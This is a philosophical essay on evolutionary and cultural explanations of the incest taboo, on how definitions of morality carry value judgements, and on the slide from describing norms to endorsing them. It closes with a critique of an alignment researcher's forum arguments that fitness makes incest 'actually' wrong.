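The 2003 result is good evidence that personal history affects how harshly people judge incest committed by strangers, but much weaker evidence about why they condemn it at all. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rankings, and a ranking shows only that one act seems worse than another. The students also all lived in a society that condemns incest. Having learned that rule could explain why they thought incest was wrong, even though it could not explain why some judged it more harshly than others.

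### From "I won't" to "nobody should"

Cofnas takes one of his two objections to Westermarck's account of the incest taboo from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams noted that people feel a sexual aversion to those they grew up with, but the taboo covers siblings, including ones they have never met. If the aversion had produced the taboo, the taboo should forbid sex between childhood companions. One reply is that people feel the aversion, look for a reason, and settle on kinship because "sister" is a more natural category than "girl I grew up with". Cofnas answers that "sister" may seem more natural only because norms about siblings already exist.

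His other objection, which he takes from Wolf, is that not wanting to do something is no reason to stop others from doing it. Parents want to favour their own children, for example, but this gives them no reason to want other parents to favour theirs, and many societies restrict favours to relatives.

Disgust might be the missing step if people who imagine a disgusting act also judge it wrong, but the evidence that they do is weak. In one experiment, psychologists hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word and then had them read about a student who chose topics for discussion. Readers rated his conduct at 14 on a 100-point scale of wrongness when the story contained the word, compared with 2.7 when it did not, but 14 hardly counts as condemnation. People also find it disgusting to eat pig brains or to pick one's nose in private, but most do not think either is immoral.

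Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed people raised on kibbutzim to test whether growing up together leads people to condemn sex within the group. In one survey, the time people had spent with opposite-sex members of their group had no significant effect on how wrong they thought sex between members would be. In a second survey, people ranked ten acts from most to least wrong, and those who had spent longer with their group judged such sex a little more harshly (a correlation of 0.34). But its average rank was 8.9, about the same as converting to another religion, while sex between siblings ranked 3.8. Growing up together had changed their judgements slightly but had not produced anything like the incest taboo.

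Both objections count against the idea that a private aversion becomes a public rule by itself. The aversion may still play a smaller role, making people readier to accept a rule that has another source and angrier when someone breaks it. The results from Santa Barbara and the kibbutzim fit this smaller role well.

### Why bystanders take an interest

A bystander may have a practical reason to object to incest. In a small band, a child with a severe disability could burden everyone, so people who noticed that incest produced such children would have a reason to forbid it to others. The anthropologist William Durham looked for signs of this in 60 societies. In 40, people named some bad consequence of incest, and in 20 of those they mentioned unhealthy offspring. Cofnas favours this explanation because it accounts for a rule against sibling incest that applies to everyone.

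People can condemn an act because they fear consequences it does not have. According to *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, many people there believe that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die, even if the couple did not know they were related. Anyone who believes this has a strong interest in whether their neighbours commit incest, but the belief itself then needs explaining.

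Other theories apply to condemnation in general. One treats it as the punishment of free riders, people who take a share of what others produce without contributing. Cosmides and Tooby (2004), in *Knowing Thyself*, argue that the human mind has an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. But someone still has to punish them. Suppose ten people hunt together, and each uses 2 units of energy to bring in 10 units of food energy, which they share equally. Anyone who stays at home saves 2 units and loses only 1, their share of what they would have brought in. Taking 3 units from them as a punishment would leave them worse off than if they had hunted. But if the punisher uses 2 units to do this, the other eight hunters benefit without any effort, and each would rather leave the job to someone else. Punishment can still evolve if it takes little effort, as gossip does, if people share the work, or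 if they also punish those who don't punish. The theory fits theft and shirking better than incest, since a sibling couple takes nothing from a common store.

People may benefit from punishing wrongdoers because it improves their reputation. Someone who speaks out against cheats suggests that he does not cheat, and he may attract partners as a result. If this theory is right, people should condemn more when others are watching. Condemnation should also impress others more when the speaker risks or loses something by it, because it is easy to condemn cheating insincerely. It is harder to say what a person gains by condemning incest, other than seeming safe to relatives.

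The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban propose that moral judgement evolved as a way for bystanders to choose sides in a dispute. If everyone backs friends and relatives, the two sides may be evenly matched and the fight long and damaging. If everyone backs the stronger party, fights are short but the strong can do as they like. When bystanders use moral judgement, they look at what each party did and side against the one who broke a known rule. Bystanders who apply the same rule end up on the same side, whoever their friends are.

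This theory explains why people will condemn a friend, and why they condemn acts that harm nobody, since a rule can coordinate bystanders without preventing any harm. But if almost any public rule can coordinate bystanders, the theory alone does not explain why so many societies share certain rules, such as the one against sibling incest. Westermarck's aversion could help explain that rule, because people who are already averse to incest have little to lose from a rule against it and would easily agree on one.

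### Three meanings of "selected against"

Writers use the phrase "selected against" for processes that differ in what becomes rarer and why.

| Process | What becomes rarer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection | An inherited tendency, because people who have it leave fewer descendants | Heritable differences between people, and a link between those differences and numbers of descendants |
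| Cultural selection | A custom, because fewer people copy it or because groups that keep it shrink | A record of how the custom spread or died out |
| Punishment by the group | An act, because people fear the penalty or the group removes offenders | A record of penalties and of how often people offend |

Incest could be "selected against" in all three ways at once. Wolf's evidence on adopted brides is relevant to an aversion that may have evolved genetically. A ban on sibling marriage might also have spread because it forced families to form alliances, whatever people believed the ban was for. In 29 of Durham's 60 societies, people punished incest, most often with death.

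The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that punishment can lead to genetic selection. He thinks that bands of hunter-gatherers shamed, expelled and sometimes killed bullies, thieves and cheats, and that over many generations this favoured people with more self-control and a stronger conscience. For this to work, offenders must leave fewer descendants and the tendency to offend must be partly inherited. If children reliably inherited a tendency to bully, and groups killed one bully in ten before he had any children, the ratio of bullies to others would fall by a tenth each generation. A tendency that half the population had at the start would be down to about half a per cent after fifty generations. Real inheritance is far less reliable, so any change would be slower. If the tendency were not inherited at all, the killings would frighten people into behaving better but have no genetic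 effect.

Westermarck and Boehm put selection and condemnation in opposite orders. In Westermarck's account, selection produced an aversion, which led to condemnation. In Boehm's, people already condemned bullies, and their condemnation caused selection against bullying. If Boehm is right, that selection doesn't explain why people first condemned bullying.

### How to tell the explanations apart

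The philosopher Veit (2019) remarks in *Modeling Morality* that behaviour leaves no fossils, and critics dismiss evolutionary explanations that lack evidence as "just-so stories". Veit defends mathematical models of the evolution of morality because they show how moral behaviour could have spread. But he also notes that many of these models work equally well whether behaviour passes from parent to child through genes or from person to person by imitation. Such a model cannot show which of the two happened.

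Brain scans also leave open whether moral judgement is a by-product of other abilities or a faculty that selection built out of older parts. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, report that every brain region known to be active in moral judgement also has other functions, which fits both views.

Better tests use cases where the explanations make different predictions. Lieberman and colleagues suggest two ways an aversion to incest could extend to other people. Selection might have favoured those who interfered with incest among their own relatives, who made up most of the people our ancestors could influence. Or people might condemn incest as a by-product of empathy, because they imagine themselves in the couple's place and recoil. If condemnation evolved to protect relatives, people should object most to incest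 in their own family and care less about strangers. If it comes from empathy, people should object more strongly the more vividly they imagine the act, and those who are slow to imagine others' feelings should object less. The students in Santa Barbara judged unnamed third parties, so their answers do not help to decide between the two explanations.

Cultural explanations predict that people will share the views of those who brought them up, even if they had no siblings. A good test would compare societies with different rules. According to Cofnas, commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred sibling marriage for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian authorities encouraged it for much longer. These cases show that culture can override or remove the taboo, but people may still have felt the aversion. Testing this would require evidence on whether couples who had grown up together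 had fewer children or separated more often, as such couples did in Taiwan.

Durham also found that small populations that marry among themselves tend to have less extensive incest taboos. Inbreeding does less harm there because harmful recessive genes have already become rarer. People may have noticed the risks and adjusted their rules, or groups with suitable rules may have done better without anyone understanding why. Records of the reasons people gave for changing a rule would help show which happened. Pope Gregory I, for instance, wrote in the late sixth century that marriages between first cousins should be forbidden because their children do not thrive. But this may not have been the real reason, since the Church also stood to inherit more property if fewer people had legitimate heirs.

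People may also condemn incest because they have thought about it and found reasons, such as the risk to children or the ease with which an older brother can pressure a younger sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point more generally. Even young children tend to distinguish harming someone from breaking a mere convention. Some researchers see this as a sign of an inborn moral grammar, but children might instead have noticed a real difference between the two acts.

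If reasons produce the judgement, removing them should weaken it. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* opens with a story designed to remove them, in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, willingly and in secret, use two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. A reader who still condemns them may be responding to an evolved aversion or to a rule learned in childhood, or may doubt that the act was harmless. Researchers who use such a story therefore also have to ask whether people believe it.

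## How the definition of morality brings values into the description

A biologist can ask why people condemn sibling incest without deciding what morality is. But to ask how morality began, she first has to decide what would count as its beginning, such as the first mother who cared for her young or the first rule that a group discussed and adopted. The philosopher Hufendiek (2025) argues in *Questioning origins* that any such decision rests on ethical or metaethical assumptions, which writers on the evolution of morality often leave unstated.

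Hufendiek argues that anyone who writes a history of morality must say which abilities had to evolve before anyone could be moral, and which norms are moral rather than, for example, rules of etiquette. She finds no agreed definition of morality in philosophy or psychology that only describes the facts. Each writer therefore has to choose a definition, and in doing so takes a side on a question in ethics, such as whether obedience is a moral value, or in metaethics, such as whether moral judgement depends on emotion. She concludes that statements about the origin of morality are mixed claims, which combine a hypothesis about the past with an assumption about what makes us moral.

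### Mixed claims about wellbeing

The term "mixed claim" comes from the philosopher of science Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*. She defines it as an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. A prudential judgement is about what is good for a person. A scientist's preference for simple or coherent theories does not make a claim mixed.

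One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes tend to have lower wellbeing. Researchers can measure a commute with a clock, but psychologists measure wellbeing in at least three ways. They may look at the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or assess how well people function, including their competence and relationships. Suppose a nurse drives ninety minutes each way to a hospital where she is proud to work. She is tense for three hours a day but says she is very satisfied with her life. Her commute lowers her wellbeing by the first measure but perhaps not by the second. To decide which result is about wellbeing, researchers have to judge what makes a life go well.

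A psychologist who picks a questionnaire because it is cheap still relies on such a judgement, even if its designers made that judgement for her. The judgement also limits what she can find. As Alexandrova notes, researchers who measure only life satisfaction will never discover someone who is doing well but constantly complains.

### Three dates for the start of morality

Hufendiek compares several recent histories of morality. In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland writes that "at the root of human moral practices are the social desires", especially attachment to family, care for friends and the need to belong. She traces these desires to changes in the brains of early mammals and to oxytocin, a hormone that mothers release while breastfeeding and that helps them bond with their young. On this account, morality originated in animals that began to care about others'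 welfare, long before humans existed.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello treats the social abilities that humans share with other primates as forerunners of morality. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he argues that the decisive step came when early humans who depended on one another for food began to see their partners as equally deserving of respect and resources. He calls this way of thinking "the ultimate source of the human sense of 'ought'".

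The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell take a broader view in *A Better Ape* (2022). They treat emotions, norms and reasoning as equally important parts of morality, and find its "first sparks" in sympathy and loyalty between relatives and friends. But they exclude purity and authority from the core moral norms because they think norms of this kind became important only with the large societies of the past few thousand years, though they accept that disgust, pride and shame are much older.

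All these writers could agree on the order of events. Mammals cared for their young, then early humans learned to treat partners as equals, and later large societies made rules about purity and obedience. Yet Churchland would date the start of morality millions of years earlier than Tomasello would. FitzPatrick's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another date, because he regards sympathy and altruism without moral judgement as only "proto-morality" and thinks morality proper needs creatures that judge how they ought to behave. The philosopher Philip Kitcher dates morality from the rules people made to correct failures of altruism.

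Historians of democracy can disagree in the same way. They know that in 1918 nearly all men but only some women in Britain could vote, and that women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. Whether British democracy began in 1918 or 1928 depends on whether a country deserves to be called a democracy if women can't vote on the same terms as men.

Hufendiek sees values behind each of the dates proposed for the origin of morality. Churchland's emphasis fits the ethics of care, a tradition associated with the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who objected to ranking a morality of rights above one of care. Tomasello's is closer to Immanuel Kant's view that people should treat each other as ends in themselves. Hufendiek says that Kumar and Campbell's claims about when purity and authority became norms are hard to test, and that the norms they count as moral are the ones that help equals cooperate.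 She suspects that they chose those norms more because of egalitarian values than because of evidence.

How a writer defines morality affects what a survey would find. Curry and colleagues counted respect for superiors among their seven moral behaviours. A team that used Kumar and Campbell's core norms would probably have left out most of the passages about such respect, even though the ethnographers had recorded the same opinions.

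### Whether a definition commits its author to anything

One can reply that a definition only identifies a subject, as when a historian defines piracy without approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the definition of morality likewise separates saying what moral theories are about from defending one.

This reply works well for Churchland. Hufendiek grants that a writer might focus on care for practical reasons, since there is more evidence about how caring behaviour evolved than about how moral reasoning did, but she says the resulting story still presents care as the highest moral virtue. Readers may take the story that way, but that does not show that Churchland has to believe care is the highest virtue.

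The reply is weaker when a writer describes the chosen step as an achievement. Tomasello says that our ancestors became "genuinely, if only locally, moral beings" when they developed cooperative rationality. "Genuinely" suggests that earlier animals, however caring, fell short. Someone who thinks care matters at least as much as equal respect could accept all his evidence and still reject that sentence.

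Hufendiek's example of guilt and shame also shows how values affect what writers count as moral. Of the philosophers Richard Joyce and Jesse Prinz, Joyce makes guilt central to the evolution of morality, while Prinz gives shame equal importance. People feel both emotions after breaking a norm. But many people in modern Western societies think of guilt as an independent person's response to failing her own standards, and of shame as a fear of what others think. Hufendiek suggests that writers who count only guilt as moral have adopted the Enlightenment's high regard for personal autonomy.

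Some of her other examples involve no value judgement. Whether moral judgement requires emotion is disputed in metaethics, but neither answer implies that anything is good or bad. A claim that rests only on such an answer is not mixed by Alexandrova's definition, which requires a value judgement, and it does not turn a description of morality into a prescription.

### Children's judgements as a source of definitions

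Hufendiek's argument depends on there being no agreed descriptive definition of morality. Philosophers began looking for one in the 1950s. R. M. Hare proposed that moral rules must apply to everyone in the same circumstances, but snobs may apply their dress code to everyone, and a dress code is not a moral rule. Others proposed that moral rules override all other rules, but people sometimes tell a white lie out of politeness and still think lying is a moral matter. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, concludes that none of the many formal conditions came close to general agreement.

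Psychologists offered another way to find a definition. If people everywhere treat some norms differently from others, researchers could call those norms moral and look for their origin without making any value judgement of their own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich describe how the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues have tested this idea since the 1970s. They told children short stories about familiar misdeeds, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school, and then asked four kinds of question:

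- Is it wrong?
- Would it still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it?
- Would it be wrong in another school or another country?
- Why is it wrong?

By the age of four, most children distinguished two kinds of misdeed. They said that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, and wrong elsewhere too, because it hurts someone. They said that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel called the first pattern of answers moral and the second conventional. He also held that moral norms are about harm, justice and rights.

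The psychologist Jonathan Haidt objected that this definition "does not travel well". The anthropologist Richard Shweder had already found evidence against it in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, where orthodox Hindus thought it seriously wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. When asked questions similar to Turiel's, they treated this as a moral offence. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these Hindus did see harm in the act, because they believed it would prevent the father's soul from reaching salvation. On this view, Hindus and Americans share the same idea of morality but disagree about the facts.

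Haidt and his colleagues made up offensive acts that seemed harmless, such as a family eating their own dog after a car had killed it, and asked people in Brazil and the United States whether anyone was hurt. Poorer people in both countries were more likely than richer people to treat such acts as moral offences, and wealth made more difference than location. But the researchers asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, not whether the act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Turiel's group does not accept punishment as a test, because people also punish breaches of convention. More recent studies by Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's. Many participants said that acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag harmed nobody, but still gave the "moral" pattern of answers.

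Kelly and colleagues tested whether people always treat harmful acts as wrong regardless of time and authority. They asked about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor, either today or three hundred years ago, when whipping was common and legal. Many participants thought it was wrong today but had been acceptable then. Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, describes a follow-up in which about half the participants accepted harming soldiers as part of their training if the authorities had approved it. The follow-up's researchers defended Turiel by pointing out that participants often explained their answers by citing the victims' consent or the usefulness of the harm. Machery answers that if any such reason excuses an exception, no result could count against Turiel's hypothesis.

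Machery and Stich consider it "very much an open question" whether Turiel's test picks out a distinct kind of judgement, and they write that "the jury is still out" on whether his definition holds across cultures. Stich, who took part in the whipping study, is more sceptical when writing alone, though he admits that he is not impartial.

The uncertainty supports Hufendiek's premise for now. However, she accepts that future research might find a descriptive definition of morality, so her evidence does not show that histories of morality must always contain mixed claims.

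Turiel's group faced this problem in a 1991 study of what American high school and college students thought about incest. Many said that incest was wrong, that it was wrong in other countries too, and that no law could make it right. By Turiel's test, these were moral judgements. But the students usually explained them by appealing to nature, religion or custom, and seldom mentioned harm, justice or rights. Turiel and his colleagues decided not to call the judgements moral, because they thought it "more precise" to keep the word for standard cases such as killing. So whether an explanation of the incest taboo explains part of morality depends on whether one defines morality by Turiel's test or by a concern with harm, justice and rights.

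Even a successful test would show only that a judgement is moral rather than conventional, not that it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some authors in this field establish that a judgement is moral and then write as though they had established that it is correct.

### Studying norms without the word "moral"

Researchers could avoid the problem by studying norms of every kind and dropping the word "moral". A biologist could then ask how people acquire rules, why they obey them and why they punish those who don't, whether the rules forbid murder or eating with the left hand. Stich expects researchers may have to do this, because he thinks what we call moral judgements will turn out to be several different kinds of judgement. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys research that has led many to a similar view, that moral judgement is not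 a distinct kind of judgement.

The definition of morality matters very little when describing a single taboo. Whether people in a society condemn sibling incest doesn't depend on what we call their condemnation, and neither does the evidence about inbreeding and childhood co-residence. Most of Hufendiek's criticism therefore doesn't apply to a statement such as "nearly all societies condemn sibling incest", as long as nobody adds that the taboo was the first moral rule.

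Anyone who wants to know about morality as a whole loses more, because they can no longer ask when it began. Haidt's complaint that politically liberal psychologists have defined morality too narrowly also has to be dropped. He and the psychologists he criticises both know that many societies have strict rules about food, clothing and respect for elders, and they disagree only about whether to call those rules moral. Stich thinks that if moral judgement is not a natural kind, neither side is right.

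Researchers might also miss a real effect, since, as Machery points out, how people classify a norm may affect how strongly they feel bound by it and how readily they punish others for breaking it. He also criticises Churchland for declining to define "moral". She describes morality in terms of caring, but also in terms of understanding other minds, solving social problems and learning social practices, and Machery objects that playing football requires much the same abilities. As a result, he says, much of her book is about social behaviour in general.

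### Recording what each society treats as serious

A researcher who wants to keep the word "moral" could apply it to whatever the members of each society treat as serious. This avoids imposing a Western list of values, but seriousness does not match what most people mean by "moral". In studies by Turiel's group, people thought it worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than to steal an eraser, though the researchers classed the dress as a breach of convention and the theft as a moral offence.

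Asking people which judgements they consider moral has a different drawback. Stich reports that Levine and colleagues put this question to Mormon, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and secular Americans and got strikingly different answers from the five groups. If "moral" means something different in each group, a finding that two groups have similar moral norms is hard to interpret.

The members of a group may also disagree. Alexandrova raises this problem for scientists who want to study "what our community calls well-being", and argues that any way of settling the disagreement would itself be normative. Researchers can avoid settling it by reporting, for example, that seven people in ten treat an offence as serious and three do not, but then they can no longer make simple statements about what the society believes. They also cannot question people who lived a hundred thousand years ago, so they cannot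 use this method to find out when morality began.

### Testing a claim whose definition contains a value

Another reply accepts that values influence the definition but denies that they need to influence the evidence. Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, defend this reply with the example of hypersegregation, a term for extreme racial separation in cities. The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton distinguished five forms of segregation, partly because of the harm they do. They called a group hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, on four of the five. Two other researchers applied this definition to the 2000 American census and found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas. Someone who saw nothing wrong with segregation would have got the same number by applying the definition to the same data.

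An archaeologist who does not value equality could test when early humans began to treat their partners as equally deserving. If the evidence supported Tomasello's date for this change, a critic who preferred Churchland's definition of morality could not dismiss the evidence, but could still deny that morality began with the change.

The comparison is less reassuring in practice, because Tomasello's definition has no equivalent of the 0.6 threshold. Suppose the remains of a camp show that everyone ate meat from the same kill. The hunters may have shared it because they thought the others deserved some, or to stop them begging. An archaeologist who hopes that early humans were egalitarian may find the first reading more natural. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* argues that values should not be kept out of the testing, and defends a direct but disciplined role for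 them in supporting the ethical side of mixed hypotheses.

### Studying what one values

Scientists often choose a subject because of their values, which does not by itself make their findings mixed claims. A doctor may study malaria because she wants to save children's lives, but the claim that mosquitoes transmit malaria contains no value judgement. She also does not approve of malaria, so choosing a subject because of one's values does not imply endorsing it.

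Unlike the doctor, writers on the evolution of morality usually admire what they study. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm says so openly in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, where he argues that early hunter-gatherers lived in fairly egalitarian groups. "My heart was in this book", he writes, and he calls the political outlook he favours "quite ancient". Hufendiek thinks his openness encourages readers to ask whether egalitarianism is really so old, and that he would be at fault only if he made it seem older than it is.

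Admiring a trait plausibly makes a writer more likely to endorse it, especially if the writer also calls it the origin of morality. That name already sounds like praise, so the writer can commend the trait without giving any reason to think it good. But Alexandrova says there are no data on whether scientists who make mixed claims are more prone to dogmatism or wishful thinking than others. Hufendiek's evidence is a small number of books whose emphasis matches the values she finds in them, which does not show that the values shaped the conclusions. A better test would be to give the same archaeological reports to scholars with different political views and ask each how old egalitarian groups are, and whether their age is a reason to favour equality today.

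## Words that slip from reporting a norm to endorsing it

Writers who agree on a definition of morality can still pass from describing a norm to endorsing it without noticing, because many moral words can do either. Logicians call this mistake equivocation. In a textbook example, feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. This argument is easy to reject because people know that some feathers are dark. The mistake is harder to spot when the word is "wrong" and the subject is incest, since most people who report that others condemn incest also condemn it themselves.

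### What "wrong" can mean

Suppose a traveller writes that in society S it is wrong for a brother and sister to marry. She may mean that most people in S condemn such marriages, or that they break a rule people there accept. Or she may be giving her own moral opinion that such marriages are wrong.

What people condemn can differ from what their rules forbid when they have the facts wrong. In a village that forbids siblings to marry, people who mistakenly believe that a married couple are siblings condemn the marriage, although it breaks none of their rules. Nobody condemns a marriage that does break the rule if nobody knows the couple are siblings.

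*Critiquing Consensual Adult Incest* describes a real case in which all three meanings matter. Pat and Allen were biological siblings, but Pat grew up in foster care and they first met when she was 18. In 1997 a judge sentenced her to five years in prison and him to eight for having a sexual relationship. The essay reports that incest is "widely considered to be morally wrong", even between consenting adults, and asks why it should be. The prison sentences show that Pat and Allen broke the law, and public opinion shows that many people would condemn them, but someone who knows both facts can still wonder whether they did anything wrong.

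An argument that ignores the difference might run as follows:

1. In S, sibling marriage is wrong.
2. This couple are siblings, and they live in S.
3. So their marriage is wrong.

Replacing "wrong" with the same paraphrase in every line tests the argument. If the paraphrase is "condemned by most people in S", the argument shows only that most people in S condemn marriages like this one. If "wrong" expresses a moral judgement throughout, line 1 is already a moral judgement, and no survey of S can establish it. The argument seems to get a moral conclusion from a survey only because "wrong" changes meaning between line 1 and line 3. A relativist could repair the argument by adding that people ought to follow the norms of the society they live in. But that is also a moral claim, and it implies that anyone who sheltered a runaway slave where law and opinion forbade it acted wrongly.

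### "Should", "maladaptive" and "error"

Other words that evolutionary writers use have a similar range of meanings.

| Word | Reading | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | Regarded as wrong in S | Most people in S condemn it |
| | Wrong by S's rules | It breaks a rule that people in S accept |
| | Wrong | People have decisive moral reason not to do it |
| "Should" | Fitness-raising | Doing it tends to raise the agent's inclusive fitness |
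| | Socially expected | People in S expect it and may penalise anyone who refuses |
| | Prudent | It serves the agent's own goals or interests |
| | Morally required | Morality requires it, whatever the agent wants |
| "Maladaptive" | Biological | It lowers fitness in a stated environment |
| | Clinical or everyday | It harms the person or defeats their purposes |
| "Error" | Misfire | An evolved response occurs outside the conditions in which it raised fitness |
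| | Mistake of fact | Someone believes something false |
| | Moral mistake | Someone cares about the wrong things |

Different senses of "should" can conflict in a single case. A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm to treat patients may father dozens of children without having to raise them. A biologist could say that he "should" do this, meaning that it raises his fitness. In other senses he should not, because his patients expect him not to, he would risk his career, and he would wrong his patients.

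A psychologist who calls a habit "maladaptive" usually means that it makes a patient's life worse. A biologist means that it lowers fitness, so a contented nun's vow of chastity is maladaptive in the biologist's sense but not necessarily in the psychologist's. If a man's drinking has ruined his health but he has eight thriving children, his drinking may be maladaptive only in the psychologist's sense. A writer who starts with the biological meaning can end up implying the disapproval that comes with the clinical one.

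"Error" can just as easily turn a description into a judgment. Parental feelings probably evolved because they led people to care for their own children. A biologist may call it a misfire when a couple have these feelings for an unrelated baby they adopted. But the couple have made no mistake of fact, because they know the child is adopted, and few people would say they care about the wrong thing.

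### Whether incest "actually is wrong"

Several of these words change meaning in a series of discussions on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The main participant is Roger Dearnaley, an independent researcher in Cambridge who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. He is interested in evolutionary biology and thinks it can explain what human values are.

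In a May 2025 discussion of the essay *The stakes of AI moral status*, he wrote that evolutionary ethics is "a science of morality" and that philosophers can only list possible answers. In another comment there, he gave a rule for finding answers. If evolutionary theory predicts that people in all cultures will share a clear intuition about a moral question, and the intuition is not a maladaptive error, then the question has an answer "(for humans)". His example was that sex with an opposite-sex sibling "actually is wrong", because inbreeding brings out harmful recessive genes. He added that it is maladaptive for everyone involved.

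The word "actually" means that Dearnaley is doing more than reporting an opinion, but his evidence concerns what people condemn and what lowers fitness. The phrase "for humans" doesn't resolve this mismatch, because it is ambiguous too. It may mean "in the opinion of humans", which makes the sentence a report, or "when humans do it", which leaves it a moral judgement about one species.

The biology is also less simple than Dearnaley suggests. On Parker's model, selection can favour incest for a brother when it doesn't for his sister, so the same act can be maladaptive for only one of them. If incest is wrong because of its effect on offspring, Dearnaley would have to say either that siblings who cannot have children do nothing wrong or that incest is wrong for another reason.

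One commenter objected that evolutionary ethics explains moral feelings without showing whether any of them are correct, citing the open question argument. Someone can agree that an act lowers fitness and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. If "wrong" simply meant "lowers fitness", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. History supports the objection. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and that inclusive fitness is a more recent and subtler idea. People who called incest wrong before these ideas existed cannot have meant that it lowered inclusive fitness.

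That settles what the word means, but a defender could reply that wrongness might still turn out to be low fitness, just as water turned out to be H₂O thousands of years after people began talking about it. But chemists had evidence for their identification, because the composition of water explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Low fitness would have to explain wrongness in the same way, and it does so poorly outside the standard examples. The fertility doctor's fraud is wrong even though it raises his fitness, and contraception isn't wrong just because it lowers fitness.

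The same commenter made this point with a more violent example. He wrote that if fitness is the standard, then Genghis Khan, who is said to have left a vast number of descendants, was "the most virtuous of men", and it would be right to kill the men of a neighbouring tribe and impregnate the women.

Dearnaley's rule gives him a partial answer. It starts from intuitions that people share across cultures. He thinks these evolved as a compromise between members of a group, so the rule doesn't judge conduct by one man's success at everyone else's expense. But he also uses fitness to correct intuitions, comparing a moral intuition that no longer serves fitness to a sweet tooth, which was useful when sugar was scarce and now leads to diabetes. If sparing the neighbouring tribe lowers the fitness of those who do it, then by his method their mercy is an error. If he wants to keep mercy and correct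 the sweet tooth, he needs some standard besides fitness for deciding which intuitions to correct.

Another participant had asked Dearnaley about enslaving and raping the women of unrelated tribes. He replied that people evolved to care about members of their own social group, and that how they apply those instincts among nations of many millions is a matter of sociology and politics. This explains why raiders might feel little guilt. He doesn't say whether the raids were wrong, which is odd because he had recommended the theory for answering moral questions.

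### Whether there is any stronger "ought"

In another LessWrong discussion, Dearnaley took a more cautious position. A reader asked him whether it is wrong for someone not to care about what society values. He answered yes, "it is considered wrong" in almost all societies. He called this a relative statement, and said it was a strong one because people who ignore their society's values often end up in prison, in exile or dead.

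The reader had asked whether such a person does wrong, but the "yes" answers whether other people would think so. The remark about prison addresses a third question, what is prudent. A dissident under a dictatorship could agree that her neighbours condemn her and that she will probably go to prison, without learning anything about whether she ought to stop.

Dearnaley answers this way because he holds, as he told the same reader, that "ought" has no well-defined meaning much beyond what most moral systems of a given social species prescribe. If he is right, the reader's question has no other answer. This is a respectable position in metaethics, but he would have to apply it consistently. His claim that incest "actually is wrong" could then mean only that most human moral systems condemn it, and the facts about recessive genes would explain the condemnation without justifying it.

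The position also makes it hard to say that most moral systems were ever mistaken. When most societies permitted slavery, the claim that slavery was wrong would have been false. Dearnaley could reply that those societies misunderstood the effects of slavery or failed to apply their own principles, and sometimes they did. But that reply doesn't cover a society that knew what slavery did to people and accepted it.

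Elsewhere in the exchange, he distinguished normative ethics, which he took to be his opinion about what people should do, from descriptive ethics, which is about what many people think they should do. In a society with a social compact, he wrote, descriptive ethics "carries a lot more weight". "Weight" may mean influence, and the opinions of millions certainly have more influence than one man's. It may also mean justification, but an opinion isn't more likely to be right just because many people hold it. By defining normative ethics as his own opinion, he had also turned the choice between describing and judging into a choice between describing his own views and describing those of many people.

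Dearnaley defended his approach by arguing that no moral system can be used to choose between moral systems, because each one comes out best by its own standards. He concluded that people have to compare systems by something "both vaguer and more practical", such as psychology, sociology or political expedience. A commenter replied that whoever does this has adopted a second-order moral system that happens to be vague and practical. Someone could then ask why that standard is the right one, and the answer would rest on yet another standard.

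The commenter is right that expedience is a standard that needs defending like any other. But the regress is a problem for every theory of what people ought to do, not just the evolutionary one. The commenter accepted this and thought that "ought" statements are either false or a special kind of description. Dearnaley's premise is also doubtful. A utilitarian, who thinks people should produce as much happiness as possible, might discover that people are happier when they keep promises without calculating the benefits, and so recommend that they believe a different theory. Moral systems can also fail by their own standards, for example by contradicting themselves or relying on false beliefs about the world.

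### A post that labels each "should"

In a February 2024 post, *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, Dearnaley explained how organisms came to have goals and conceded that he had "lost (or at least not explained)" the sense in which "ought" carries moral authority. He proposed to use the word as engineers do when they say that a bridge ought to have a certain kind of beam, meaning that it will otherwise collapse. Yet he then wrote that an aligned AI system will not wish to be a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, and that people "should not" treat it as one, without naming the engineering goal this would serve. He also concluded that evolved beings "inherently" have a different ethical status from constructed ones, although an engineer's "ought" always depends on a goal that someone has chosen.

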